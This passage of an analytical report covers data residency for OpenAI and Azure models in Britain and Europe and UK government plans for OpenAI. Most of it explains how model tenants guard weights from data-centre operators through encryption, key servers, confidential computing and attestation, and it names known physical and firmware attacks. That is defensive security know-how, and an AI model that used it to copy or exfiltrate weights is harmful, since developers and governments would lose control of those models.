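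It is less certain that Britain has kept up since then. When GPT-5.6 arrived in July, Microsoft announced global and Data Zone versions but did not mention a regional one. For comparison, Hamamoto (2026) found in September, in *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?*, that customers could reserve GPT-5.4 for use inside Japan, but not GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. Customers who require a model to run in a single country seem to get new models later, if at all.

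Microsoft has published two definitions of the EU Data Zone. Its availability tables limit processing to EU member states. Its guide to deployment types uses a wider area, the "EU Data Boundary", and lists the countries whose regions were in the zone in May 2026: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The guide is probably more reliable because its list is dated. If so, a Norwegian customer's Data Zone request may run in Norway, and Microsoft could use Narvik for such requests once the site opens. Portugal was not on the list, so Data Zone requests should not have gone to Nscale's GPUs at Sines then, but Microsoft reserves the right to add regions without notice.

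Microsoft has also loosened its regional promise. Hamamoto quotes an August 2026 version of Microsoft's guide that lets Microsoft move regional requests between regions "within that geography for operational purposes". A geography is normally a single country, and Hamamoto reads it that way for Japan. On that reading, a request to UK South could run in Azure's other British region, UK West, but would stay in Britain. Microsoft's June tables, however, give "Europe" as an example of a geography, which would make the promise much weaker. The national reading is more likely, because Microsoft recommends regional deployments to customers who must keep processing in one place.

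Microsoft's abuse monitoring works differently from that of ChatGPT Business. According to Hamamoto's reading of Microsoft's privacy terms, Microsoft stores abuse-monitoring data in the customer's geography, even under a global deployment. Microsoft staff may examine prompts and replies for harmful content, and some large customers can apply to change this.

### One request from London

Suppose an insurer in London uses OpenAI's API with the UK setting to summarise a claim. Its software encrypts the claim and sends it to OpenAI's British address. OpenAI then passes the text to GPUs in a country of its choice. Those GPUs use their local copy of the weights to generate the summary and send it back. If the feature in use saves the exchange, OpenAI stores it in Britain.

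The insurer could use OpenAI's European address instead. Cloudflare, a network company that works for OpenAI, would then decrypt the request inside the European region, and OpenAI would run the model there. OpenAI promises decryption within the region for its American and European addresses, but not for its British one.

The table follows the same request through each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Where saved prompts and replies are | Where the GPUs are | Where a copy of the weights must be |
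|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, UK setting | Britain, possibly with temporary copies elsewhere | Wherever OpenAI chooses | Wherever those GPUs are; not necessarily Britain |
| OpenAI API, European setting | EEA or Switzerland | EEA or Switzerland | EEA or Switzerland |
| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, UK storage | Britain | Wherever OpenAI chooses | Wherever those GPUs are; not necessarily Britain |
| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, European storage and inference | EEA or Switzerland | EEA or Switzerland | EEA or Switzerland |
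| ChatGPT Business, storage outside the United States | The chosen region, with a temporary copy in the United States | Wherever OpenAI chooses | Wherever those GPUs are |
| Azure global, set up in UK South | Britain | Any Azure region | Wherever those GPUs are; not necessarily Britain |
| Azure Data Zone, set up in Sweden Central | Sweden | A country in the EU Data Zone | The same country as the GPUs |
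| Azure regional, set up in UK South | Britain | Britain | Britain |

The Data Zone row starts in Sweden because Microsoft did not let customers set up an EU Data Zone deployment in a British region. An insurer that chose this option would have to store its data outside Britain as well.

### Which building, whose machines, and for how long?

If OpenAI promises to run inference in a region, a copy of the weights must be there, but the promise does not specify the building. OpenAI names Cloudflare in its API documentation but does not name the owner of the GPUs that serve European customers, which could be OpenAI, Microsoft or another supplier. The GPUs are not at Narvik, because that site has not opened yet.

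The promise also does not establish how long a copy of the weights stays in a region. OpenAI and Microsoft promise where they will process a request, which they could do by loading the weights that morning and deleting them that night. They probably keep a popular model loaded for months. When they withdraw a model from a region, they may delete its weights at once or leave them on the drives, and the residency terms do not require either.

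A country where OpenAI offers only data storage may still have weights. OpenAI says it "may" process British customers' requests abroad, so it could process some of them in Britain. Microsoft's regional service puts OpenAI's weights in Britain regardless of OpenAI's own residency offer.

OpenAI does not mention model weights in any of its data residency terms for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu or Business. It lets some customers encrypt their stored content with keys they control, but those keys do not affect who can read the weights.

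Microsoft mentions weights in one case, when a customer fine-tunes a model by training it further on the customer's own examples. In announcing a new fine-tuning service, Microsoft warned that it might copy the customer's training data and "the resulting model weights" to another Azure region. It directed customers who needed data residency to regional training, which it then offered at two American sites and in Sweden. The warning covers the customised model, and Microsoft's rules on deployment types contain no similar statement about where OpenAI's original weights are held.

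## Which government and national-security uses were planned for OpenAI models in Britain?

OpenAI and the British government agreed in July 2025 to explore uses of OpenAI's models in public services, including justice, defence and security. OpenAI later named "national security partnerships" as a possible use of Stargate UK. The confirmed deployments are office tools for civil servants and a chatbot for small businesses. Neither OpenAI nor the government has announced any defence or intelligence use of the models on British hardware.

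### The memorandum of July 2025

Sam Altman and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 21 July 2025, eight weeks before OpenAI announced Stargate UK. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and leaves future procurement decisions open, so it gave OpenAI no contract. It contains no budget, deadline or named site.

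On public services, the two sides agreed to look for ways to use advanced models across government. This "may include" projects to develop "sovereign solutions" in areas such as justice, defence and security, and education technology. This is the memorandum's only mention of defence.

OpenAI was to help DSIT find "potential routes" to the government's infrastructure goals, possibly by taking part in AI Growth Zones. Stargate UK was to do this at Cobalt Park, in the North East's zone. The memorandum also mentioned training and evaluating new models in Britain, but OpenAI presented Stargate UK as a place to run finished models.

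Under a separate part on security risks, OpenAI and the government might expand OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and set up a new programme to share technical information. The purpose was to study the models' risks, not to use the models for intelligence or military work.

On the day of signing, OpenAI (2025) described all this as "non-binding commitments to explore". DSIT, the department that signed for Britain, also seems to have lost its role since. *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* (Giacomelli, 2026) appeared in September 2026, and in December the AI minister announced new contracts through the Cabinet Office.

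### The uses named for Stargate UK

In its announcement of Stargate UK, OpenAI gave four examples of "specialist use cases": critical public services, regulated industries like finance, research projects and national security partnerships. It named no customers for these uses, and mentioned NatWest and Oxford University only as existing users of its technology.

These customers would have different reasons to care where a model runs. A bank may need to show its regulator that it can inspect an important supplier and cope if the supplier fails. A hospital or benefits office holds personal records that British law protects. A national-security body may need machines that no outsider can reach, and locating a data centre in Britain does not by itself ensure that.

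### What do departments actually use?

The largest deployment with a published number of users is at the Ministry of Justice. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that 2,500 of the ministry's employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise, after a pilot in which staff used it for writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis.

The government promised large savings. According to the UK Government's *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, thousands of staff would use AI to cut 240,000 days of administration and spend more time supervising offenders. The ChatGPT licences alone are unlikely to achieve that:

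240,000 days ÷ 2,500 users = 96 days per user

That is more than four months of work each. The figure presumably covers other AI tools and more staff, or adds up several years.

*Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (Kirkwood, 2025) criticised the agreement, although "powered by" is a strong way to describe 2,500 licences for office work. Under OpenAI's UK data residency terms, the ministry's saved conversations are stored in Britain, but the model may run elsewhere.

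The table separates these deployments from the plans for Stargate UK.

| Use | Status | Users | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise at the Ministry of Justice | Agreement announced in October 2025 | 2,500 employees | Wherever OpenAI chooses |
| Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants | Some tools used OpenAI's technology by July 2025 | No figure from OpenAI | No location announced |
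| Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations | In use by July 2025 | No figure from OpenAI | No location announced |
| Chatbot giving business advice from GOV.UK | Built by July 2025 | Thousands of small businesses | No location announced |
| Public services, finance, research and national security on Stargate UK | Planned, then paused | None announced | Would have been Britain |

OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK in April 2026 did not stop the first four uses. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was still "delivering on the commitments" in the memorandum to bring frontier AI into public services. The memorandum contains no binding commitments and the spokesperson named no particular service, so it is hard to check whether OpenAI has done what it promised. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over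 energy costs and regulation* reported that talks with the project's partners were continuing. Ministers do not appear to have said publicly which of the planned uses would go ahead without Stargate UK.

### Is there any defence or intelligence use?

The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that no large, open programme exists, but weaker evidence against secret work, because intelligence agencies seldom name their suppliers. Even ordinary office use may be hard to trace. The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026).

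On 2 December 2026, the government announced a £3.1 million defence AI contract for Arondite, a British company whose Cobalt software the Royal Navy and other forces already use (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). The software is unrelated to Cobalt Park. The contract is meant to let the armed forces switch from one supplier's AI model to another's without replacing the underlying systems. OpenAI could in principle be one of those suppliers, but the government did not name it.

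OpenAI's work for the American military is much more public. In February 2026, the company announced a custom ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million users (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for the platform's unclassified work only at the end of August, after months of security testing. Since approval for unclassified work took that long in OpenAI's own country, a classified British service would probably not have been ready soon after the first GPUs arrived at Cobalt Park.

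### What do official, secret and top secret work require?

The British government classifies information at three levels, based mainly on how much harm a leak could do. Under the Cabinet Office's classification policy, the higher levels need separate equipment and stricter rules for staff.

| Level | What it covers | Normal hosting | What this means for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Most government work, including much personal data | Suitable commercial cloud services, with extra care for sensitive material | They can stay with the developer or its cloud company |
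| Secret | Material whose exposure could threaten life or seriously damage national security | Secure networks on dedicated, protected equipment | A copy has to go inside the protected system |
| Top secret | Exceptionally sensitive national-security material | Highly secured, dedicated equipment with the strictest controls | A copy has to go inside, where even fewer people can reach it |

Staff who regularly handle secret material normally need a clearance called Security Check. Frequent access to top secret material requires Developed Vetting, a much more intrusive investigation.

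Ministry of Justice employees use ChatGPT, a shared commercial product, for official work. They send text to the model, and OpenAI keeps custody of the weights. A department can also run a model itself, an approach that *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes at the Department for Business and Trade. This normally requires an open-weight model, since OpenAI does not give ordinary customers the weights of its leading models.

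Secret work reverses the direction of travel. Suppose a defence team wants an OpenAI model to summarise secret reports. The reports cannot leave the protected network, so the model must come to them:

1. OpenAI, or a cloud company with a licence, prepares an encrypted copy of the weights and the program that runs them.
2. Security staff check the files and move them into the protected network, on a drive or through a one-way link.
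3. Cleared administrators decrypt the weights and load them onto GPUs with no connection to the public internet.
4. The prompts, replies and logs stay inside.
5. When OpenAI releases an update, the staff repeat the process, or decide not to install it.

From then on OpenAI cannot watch for misuse or switch the copy off remotely. It could ask the government to admit some cleared OpenAI employees, or require by contract that the staff delete the copy after a certain date, but it would depend on people inside to tell it what happened. The weights might still be safer from outside thieves there than in a commercial data centre, because the guards, vetting and isolation that protect the reports also protect the model.

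An isolated system of this kind (often called an enclave) could be small. A single rack of 72 GPUs, enough for nine copies of the illustrative two-trillion-weight model, would need about 160 to 240 kW at the rates of Nscale's other projects. National-security work could therefore have begun with far fewer than the 8,000 GPUs of Stargate UK's first stage. Even in Tyneside, those GPUs would have been suitable for secret work only if the government had separated some of them from the rest, secured the rooms and obtained security clearance for everyone with access, including any technicians from the building's owner who replaced drives.

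An enemy may capture a computer that soldiers use in the field, along with any model stored on it. Open-weight models have an advantage here because the enemy could download them anyway. The law firm CMS describes a government programme, with $1 million from Meta, to build open-source tools, including offline systems for defence and national-security teams.

### Anthropic, Google and Norway

OpenAI's memorandum was not exclusive. The government had signed a similar one with Anthropic in February 2025 and announced a partnership with Google DeepMind shortly before the OpenAI memorandum, according to DESIblitz (2025). Critics called the Google deal "dangerously naive" because it might make the public sector too dependent on private technology companies and those companies harder to regulate.

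Anthropic has no counterpart to Stargate UK. But a government department that only needs a model to run in Britain can already buy Claude through AWS or an OpenAI model through Microsoft, though not always the newest version.

Stargate UK was specifically for OpenAI's models. By contrast, Norwegian start-ups and researchers were once promised priority access to computing power at Narvik, which would have let them run models of their own choice.

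### Does hosting a model in Britain make it sovereign?

Kyle said the partnership with OpenAI would give Britain "agency" over the technology. It is reasonable to think local hosting helps with this. British courts and officials can more easily give orders to people in Britain than to people in Texas, a customer's data need not cross a border, and a British data centre could keep working if an undersea cable failed. A provider with plenty of GPUs in Britain would also have less reason to serve British customers last during a shortage.

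The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made the legal part of this case in a letter of 15 April 2026, six days after the pause. Computer Weekly reports that he was replying to a question about American laws that might affect British data held by Microsoft, AWS and Palantir. He said these companies "do not possess sovereign authority" and must obey British law when they operate in Britain. That is true, but American companies must also obey American law, so his answer is incomplete.

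The main objection is that OpenAI would still control the model. It would decide which versions to offer in Britain and when to update or withdraw them, and Washington could influence those decisions, as it did in June 2026. The Trump administration directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kerry, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, 2026). OpenAI then confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

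The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as one of several reversals. The episode had already shown that local hosting did not guarantee access. AWS was running Fable 5 in Stockholm when the restrictions began, and the service stopped anyway. Although the weights were in Europe, an American developer and an American cloud company controlled access to them.

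In July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee similarly warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the committee also criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as "leverage", which holds that Britain can have a sovereign capability without owning every layer of the technology. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, doubted that leverage would be enough. The committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published in June, had already called dependence on overseas technology a weakness that adversaries could exploit.

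The objection is strongest against a shared commercial service, which OpenAI can change or switch off from abroad, and weaker against an isolated enclave. Weights do not expire, so cleared British staff with the keys and the necessary software could keep an old version running even if OpenAI stopped sending updates. Whether they would be allowed to depends on the licence and the law. The model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

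Open-weight models avoid most of this dependence, and the government has begun to pay for them on a small scale. Its other contract of 2 December gave Doubleword, a British company, £2 million to provide access to leading open-weight models on "UK sovereign infrastructure" over 18 months. If Doubleword spent all of that on renting GPUs at the $5.00 an hour SemiAnalysis quotes, it could afford about 40 for the 18 months, compared with the 8,000 OpenAI once said it would explore.

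## How can a tenant stop the data centre's operator from reading its weights?

A tenant can keep its weights encrypted, hold the key outside the operator's control, and release it only to a server running approved software with confidential computing switched on. This should stop the operator's administrators from reading the weights with their usual logins and tools. It protects less well against physical tampering with the server, which the operator's staff are best placed to do.

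Without confidential computing, a tenant whose model is running has to rely much more on the operator's honesty and internal rules.

### Eight steps from the developer's store to the GPU

Suppose an American developer rents a server with eight Nvidia GPUs in Norway to run the illustrative two-trillion-weight model, a 2 TB file. The steps below adapt the design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) to Nvidia's chips. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.)

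1. Transfer. The developer encrypts the file and sends it to Norway, which takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Network companies along the way handle only scrambled data. A thief would do better to attack the developer's own store, where an unencrypted original may remain.
2. Storage. The encrypted file sits on drives in the data centre. The operator can copy it or remove a drive, but cannot read the contents without the key. A patient thief might keep a copy for years in the hope of getting the key or breaking the encryption.
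3. Attestation. The developer's software starts inside a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the server whose memory the operator's software cannot read. The processor and GPUs produce attestation reports, which are signed records of the hardware and software they are running. The developer's key server checks these reports. If the operator has substituted software that leaks weights, the reports will not match and the key server will refuse to release the key.
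4. Key release. The key server encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can open it, and the operator's network carries a message that the operator cannot read. Anyone who can change the key server's rules could send the key to a different machine, so the developer's own administrators are a risk here.
5. Decryption. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in the processor's protected memory. On an ordinary server, the operator's virtualisation software could read them at this point. On a confidential one, the main danger is a flaw or malicious code in the approved software.
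6. Loading. The weights travel to the GPUs through an area of memory that the operator can see. The virtual machine therefore encrypts them again, using temporary keys that it shares with the GPUs.
7. Serving. The GPUs hold the weights unencrypted while they calculate, and a hardware barrier stops the rest of the server from reading that memory. The developer's program can still read the weights, so the developer must make sure it never sends them out.
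8. Erasure. When the developer shuts the virtual machine down, the GPUs delete their temporary keys and wipe their memory. The encrypted file may remain on drives and in backups. The developer cannot check that the operator has deleted every copy, but it can destroy the key, which makes all of them unreadable.

In this example the developer is also the tenant. If Microsoft ran an OpenAI model at Narvik and owned the key server, the same steps would keep the weights from Nscale but not from Microsoft.

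### The operator's ways into a server

Anyone who can enter the server room can remove drives, replace parts or attach devices without a password, although the data on the drives may be encrypted.

Administrators can also reach a server remotely through its management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that has its own network connection and works independently of the tenant's operating system. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), an administrator who logs in to the controller can use the server as if sitting at its keyboard and screen, control its power and update its firmware.

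Firmware, each device's built-in software, starts before the operating system, so an altered version could undermine everything that runs afterwards. Manufacturers sign their firmware to prevent this, and Nvidia's GPUs run only versions Nvidia has signed.

Many new servers also have a network card with its own processor, such as Nvidia's BlueField-4. The operator uses the card to set up the server and to protect tenants from each other by separating their traffic. StorageReview describes the BlueField-4's security system as a single control point for setting up, isolating and running large AI installations. Whoever controls the card can also redirect or record a tenant's traffic, so the tenant should encrypt anything sensitive before it reaches the card.

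Two kinds of software give an operator easier access. The virtualisation layer divides a physical server into several virtual ones and, on ordinary hardware, can read the memory of all of them. Scheduling software, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, assigns programs to machines. Its administrator may be able to open a command line inside a running program, read the program's stored passwords or start another program beside it.

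The companies that make the chips and servers may also need access when something breaks. A support engineer might log in remotely or ask for a diagnostic file, which can contain part of the machine's memory. Tenants can insist on approving each session and checking files before they leave the site.

### Bare metal or a managed cluster?

Nscale rents out whole servers as bare metal and also sells virtual machines and managed services based on Kubernetes and Slurm. The table compares what an operator can normally do when it rents out bare metal and when it manages the whole cluster, though the details depend on the contract.

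| Point of access | Bare metal | Managed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Operator can enter, remove drives and replace parts | The same |
| Management controller | Operator usually keeps control | Operator keeps control |
| Firmware | Operator can usually update it, especially between tenants | Operator can update it as part of routine maintenance |
| Network card | Operator usually controls it | Operator controls it |
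| Virtualisation layer | Tenant installs its own or does without | Operator runs it |
| Scheduling software | Tenant runs it | Operator runs it |
| Reading weights from an ordinary server's memory | Operator would normally have to tamper with hardware or firmware, or get a login from the tenant | Operator's normal administrator tools may be enough |

Bare metal makes casual snooping much harder. The tenant still has to trust that nobody altered the server's firmware before handover and that nobody will misuse its management controller afterwards.

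Confidential computing can protect weights in either arrangement. In a managed cluster, the operator can start and stop the tenant's confidential virtual machine but can't see inside it. However, Nvidia limits how operators can divide the hardware. For Kubernetes clusters, Nvidia's *Release Notes* require every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode, and a tenant that needs several GPUs must put all the server's GPUs in one confidential virtual machine.

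### Where should the key be?

Companies often keep important keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request without revealing it. These devices are too slow to decrypt terabytes of weights, so the owner normally uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key inside the module encrypts the data key. When a server loads the model, the module decrypts the data key for it.

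The safety of this arrangement depends on who runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | It may already support attestation checks | The provider can technically reach the keys, and so can a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account |
| The developer's own machine, outside that cloud | The provider cannot change the rules for releasing keys | The developer must build the service securely and protect its connection to the cloud |
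| Inside the protected environment that runs the model | The key never leaves that environment | It is difficult to build, partly because the environment may have no permanent storage |

Cloud companies often advertise "customer-managed" keys. The customer sets the rules for these keys, but the keys usually stay on the cloud provider's equipment. They could still protect the weights well if a different company operates the data centre. For instance, if Microsoft kept the keys for Narvik in one of its own data centres, Nscale's staff would have no direct access to them.

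Even with good key management, an administrator of an ordinary server may be able to copy the weights, or the data key, from memory while the model is in use. Withdrawing the key later only stops the server from loading the model again after a restart. Homomorphic encryption would avoid the problem because it allows calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not ready for large AI models.

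The owner can at least watch for misuse by recording every request for a key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the model, so that requests at any other time would fail.

### What does confidential computing protect?

Confidential computing is designed to protect the weights while they are in use. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, it also requires a main processor that supports it, either an Intel chip with TDX or an AMD chip with SEV. The processor encrypts the confidential virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's virtualisation software never receives.

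The GPU encrypts data travelling to and from the processor and blocks outside access to its own memory. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it also disables a connection that engineers use for debugging and lets the management controller read only basic information about the card's health.

Sources disagree about whether the newer GPUs encrypt their memory as well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Nvidia added memory encryption with Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300, but it was written without access to a Blackwell GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which did test Blackwell, describes the memory as blocked off but unencrypted. Yin and Wang are probably right, since Nvidia's 2025 white paper mentions encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs but not encrypted GPU memory. The difference would matter mainly to an attacker who could open the chip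 package and probe the memory inside, which is extremely difficult.

### What does attestation prove?

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the process for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU. Nvidia builds a unique secret key into each chip at the factory. The GPU derives a second key from the first and uses it to sign a report containing 64 measurements, or digital fingerprints, of its firmware and settings. The software checking the report follows a chain of certificates back to Nvidia, checks with Nvidia whether any have been cancelled, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's list of approved values. The main processor supplies a separate report on the virtual machine.

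If the checks succeed, the tenant has good evidence that it is dealing with a genuine Nvidia GPU running approved firmware. The checks do not show which building the GPU is in, who can enter the room, or whether the approved software is safe. To check the software's safety, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties inspect its source code and then each build it independently, to confirm that the version on the server matches the code they inspected.

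The tenant also has to trust Nvidia, which issues the certificates, approves the firmware and keeps much of the design secret. Gu and colleagues examined traffic between the processor and the GPU and found that Nvidia encrypted the contents of commands but left some of the accompanying control information exposed. They reported their findings to Nvidia. They did not show that an operator could use these weaknesses to read a model's weights, but they could not fully assess the closed parts of the system.

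### Which GPUs support it for large models?

Protecting each GPU separately is not enough for a frontier model, because the links between GPUs carry its intermediate results and sometimes its weights.

| Nvidia system | Confidential computing across several GPUs | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper servers with eight GPUs | Yes, if one tenant takes all eight | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell servers (HGX B200 and B300) | Up to eight GPUs | Encrypted |
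| GB300 racks with 72 GPUs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Vera Rubin racks with 72 GPUs | Whole rack | Encrypted |

It is unclear whether GB300 racks support confidential computing, which matters because Microsoft has ordered about 52,000 GB300s for Narvik. The server maker Supermicro advertises the feature on these racks in *Secure AI*. But Nvidia's white paper requires an Intel or AMD processor, and a GB300 rack uses Nvidia's Grace processor. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists the eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers as supporting confidential computing across several GPUs but does not mention GB300 racks. A tenant at Narvik should therefore ask exactly which protections work on the machines it is renting, rather than infer them from the presence of Blackwell GPUs.

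Confidential computing is more clearly available for the Rubin GPUs that Microsoft has ordered, if Nscale installs them in Vera Rubin racks. StorageReview calls these the first racks to offer Nvidia's confidential computing across the whole system. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists both Nscale and Microsoft Azure among the companies adopting the technology, without naming sites. But checking a whole rack is harder than checking one GPU. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June, a speaker from Nvidia was due to discuss the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

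An eight-GPU limit is tight for the largest models. The illustrative model just fits at one byte per weight. At two bytes, the tenant would have to split it between two protected servers and encrypt the traffic between them.

### How much speed does it cost?

With well-chosen settings, confidential computing slows inference by a few per cent. Poor settings can cost a quarter of the output or more.

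| Tests | GPU | Loss of output in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | About 1–3% with good settings; 30–40% with poor ones |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% with standard software on demanding workloads |
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

All three sets of tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. But their general findings are more believable because the tests used different models and software, and because Asad and Grunseid, and Yin and Wang, also published their unfavourable results.

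In confidential mode, the GPU calculates at almost full speed, reaching 99.8% of its normal speed in Yin and Wang's test of basic arithmetic. Most of the delay comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the processor to the GPU took about 12 millionths of a second longer. In a simulated model that sent 181 instructions for each step of its answer, confidential mode made the work 2.4 times slower. Bundling the instructions in advance reduced the slowdown to 4%.

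Yin and Wang recovered much of the lost speed by changing one setting. They describe the remaining cost for one model as about 1%, but that compares two machines that both use the new setting. Compared with the fastest ordinary set-up, the confidential machine still produced about 9% less:

4,522 − 4,104 = 418 fewer units of text per second
418 ÷ 4,522 ≈ 9%

Loading weights can also take much longer in confidential mode. With standard software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion weights, but they cut this to 8.4 seconds by using several encrypted channels at once. A delay of a few minutes matters mainly when the tenant often switches models rather than running one for weeks.

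For a large customer, even a small percentage is expensive. If Microsoft lost 3% of the output of 52,000 GPUs, the effect would be like losing 1,560 of them, and a 25% loss would be like losing 13,000. A tenant might decide that the protection is worth 3% but not 25%, so good engineering makes it more likely that companies will switch the feature on. (Training costs more. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% on eight GPUs.)

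### What can an operator still do?

Confidential computing keeps data secret and detects certain kinds of tampering, but it does not guarantee that the service will keep running, because the operator can always turn the machines off.

Operators still control some of the software around the GPUs. On the B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, the operator ran the program that sets up the links between GPUs. The tenant could check that the links were working and encrypted, but attestation did not cover that program or the routes it had set. Yin and Wang advise companies to tell customers about this gap.

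Physical tampering is a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections on recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the work also undermined attestation of Nvidia GPUs, which depends on the processor's confidential virtual machine. If an attacker can make an unsafe machine pass attestation, the tenant's key server may release the key.

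Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to withstand this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier position that such attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company did not plan to provide a fix. AMD also considered another flaw that requires physical access out of scope, but according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notice, it issued updates for several processors in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

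These replies are reasonable for a customer worried mainly about remote hackers, but less reassuring for a tenant that wants protection from the company running the building. Nvidia's white paper adds to the confusion by promising protection against "basic physical attacks" and excluding only "sophisticated" ones. Since Nvidia relies on Intel's or AMD's processors for part of that protection, a tenant needs to read all the manufacturers' exclusions together.

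Tom's Hardware reported another problem in 2026. Researchers found that a cloud company controlling a server's firmware could defeat AMD's protection and read a confidential virtual machine's memory. AMD's design was meant to prevent this, since it assumes that the cloud company's firmware may be hostile.

Tenants can reduce these risks with ordinary physical security. They might put their servers in a locked cage, record every visit on cameras that the operator does not control, and require two people to be present for repairs. They can also destroy failed drives on site and withhold keys from any server that has been opened until they have inspected it. These measures make tampering harder to hide, but they do not make it impossible.

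### How much security is enough?

The best-known scale for answering this question comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* there. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels according to the attacker that a developer should be able to resist:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional criminals looking for easy opportunities.
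- Level 3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by leading state hacking organisations.
- Level 5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

For levels 4 and 5, RAND strongly recommended confidential computing once suitable technology was available. The protected environment should resist physical attacks, create and store the key for the weights itself, and run only code that experts had audited and signed. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND considered level 5, which requires protecting models from the most capable attackers, "currently not feasible" for internet-connected models and thought some of the necessary measures could take five years.

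Nvidia has since extended confidential computing from single GPUs to groups of eight and then to whole racks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn security level 5 into detailed requirements for AI data centres, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national American effort to reach it. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied a similar five-level scale to the research methods behind the models. These methods are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

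A rented data centre that relied only on Intel's or AMD's confidential computing would fall short of level 4 in RAND's 2024 criteria, because neither company promises protection against the physical attacks researchers have demonstrated. To get closer to level 4, the tenant would need a say in who enters the server room and who repairs the machines.

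## What do public documents say about keys and administrators at these sites?

Nscale has not publicly named the company that will hold the encryption keys for model weights at Narvik, and it never named one for Loughton or Stargate UK. Its published material on its general services shows that it normally keeps control of firmware and networks. The terms for Narvik are in its private contract with Microsoft.

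Three public documents come closest to answering the question. Computacenter's *AI Platform As A Service on Nscale Sovereign AI Cloud* is a sales listing for British public bodies from an IT supplier that resells Nscale's cloud. Nscale's *Sub-processors* (2026) covers outside companies that may handle personal data for Nscale, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* sets rules for everyone who uses its machines. All three are general documents, and Microsoft has probably negotiated terms that replace or add to them.

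| Question | Computacenter's listing | Nscale's sub-processor page | Nscale's acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter the halls? | On-site support staff | Data centre providers, under controls | Not stated |
| Who administers servers and firmware? | Nscale | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who holds the encryption keys? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does it mention weights? | Yes, among the backups | No, only personal data | No |
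| Who must hear of an authority's demand? | Not stated | Not stated | No duty to tell the customer |
| Which law governs the contract? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Who may enter, and who may log in?

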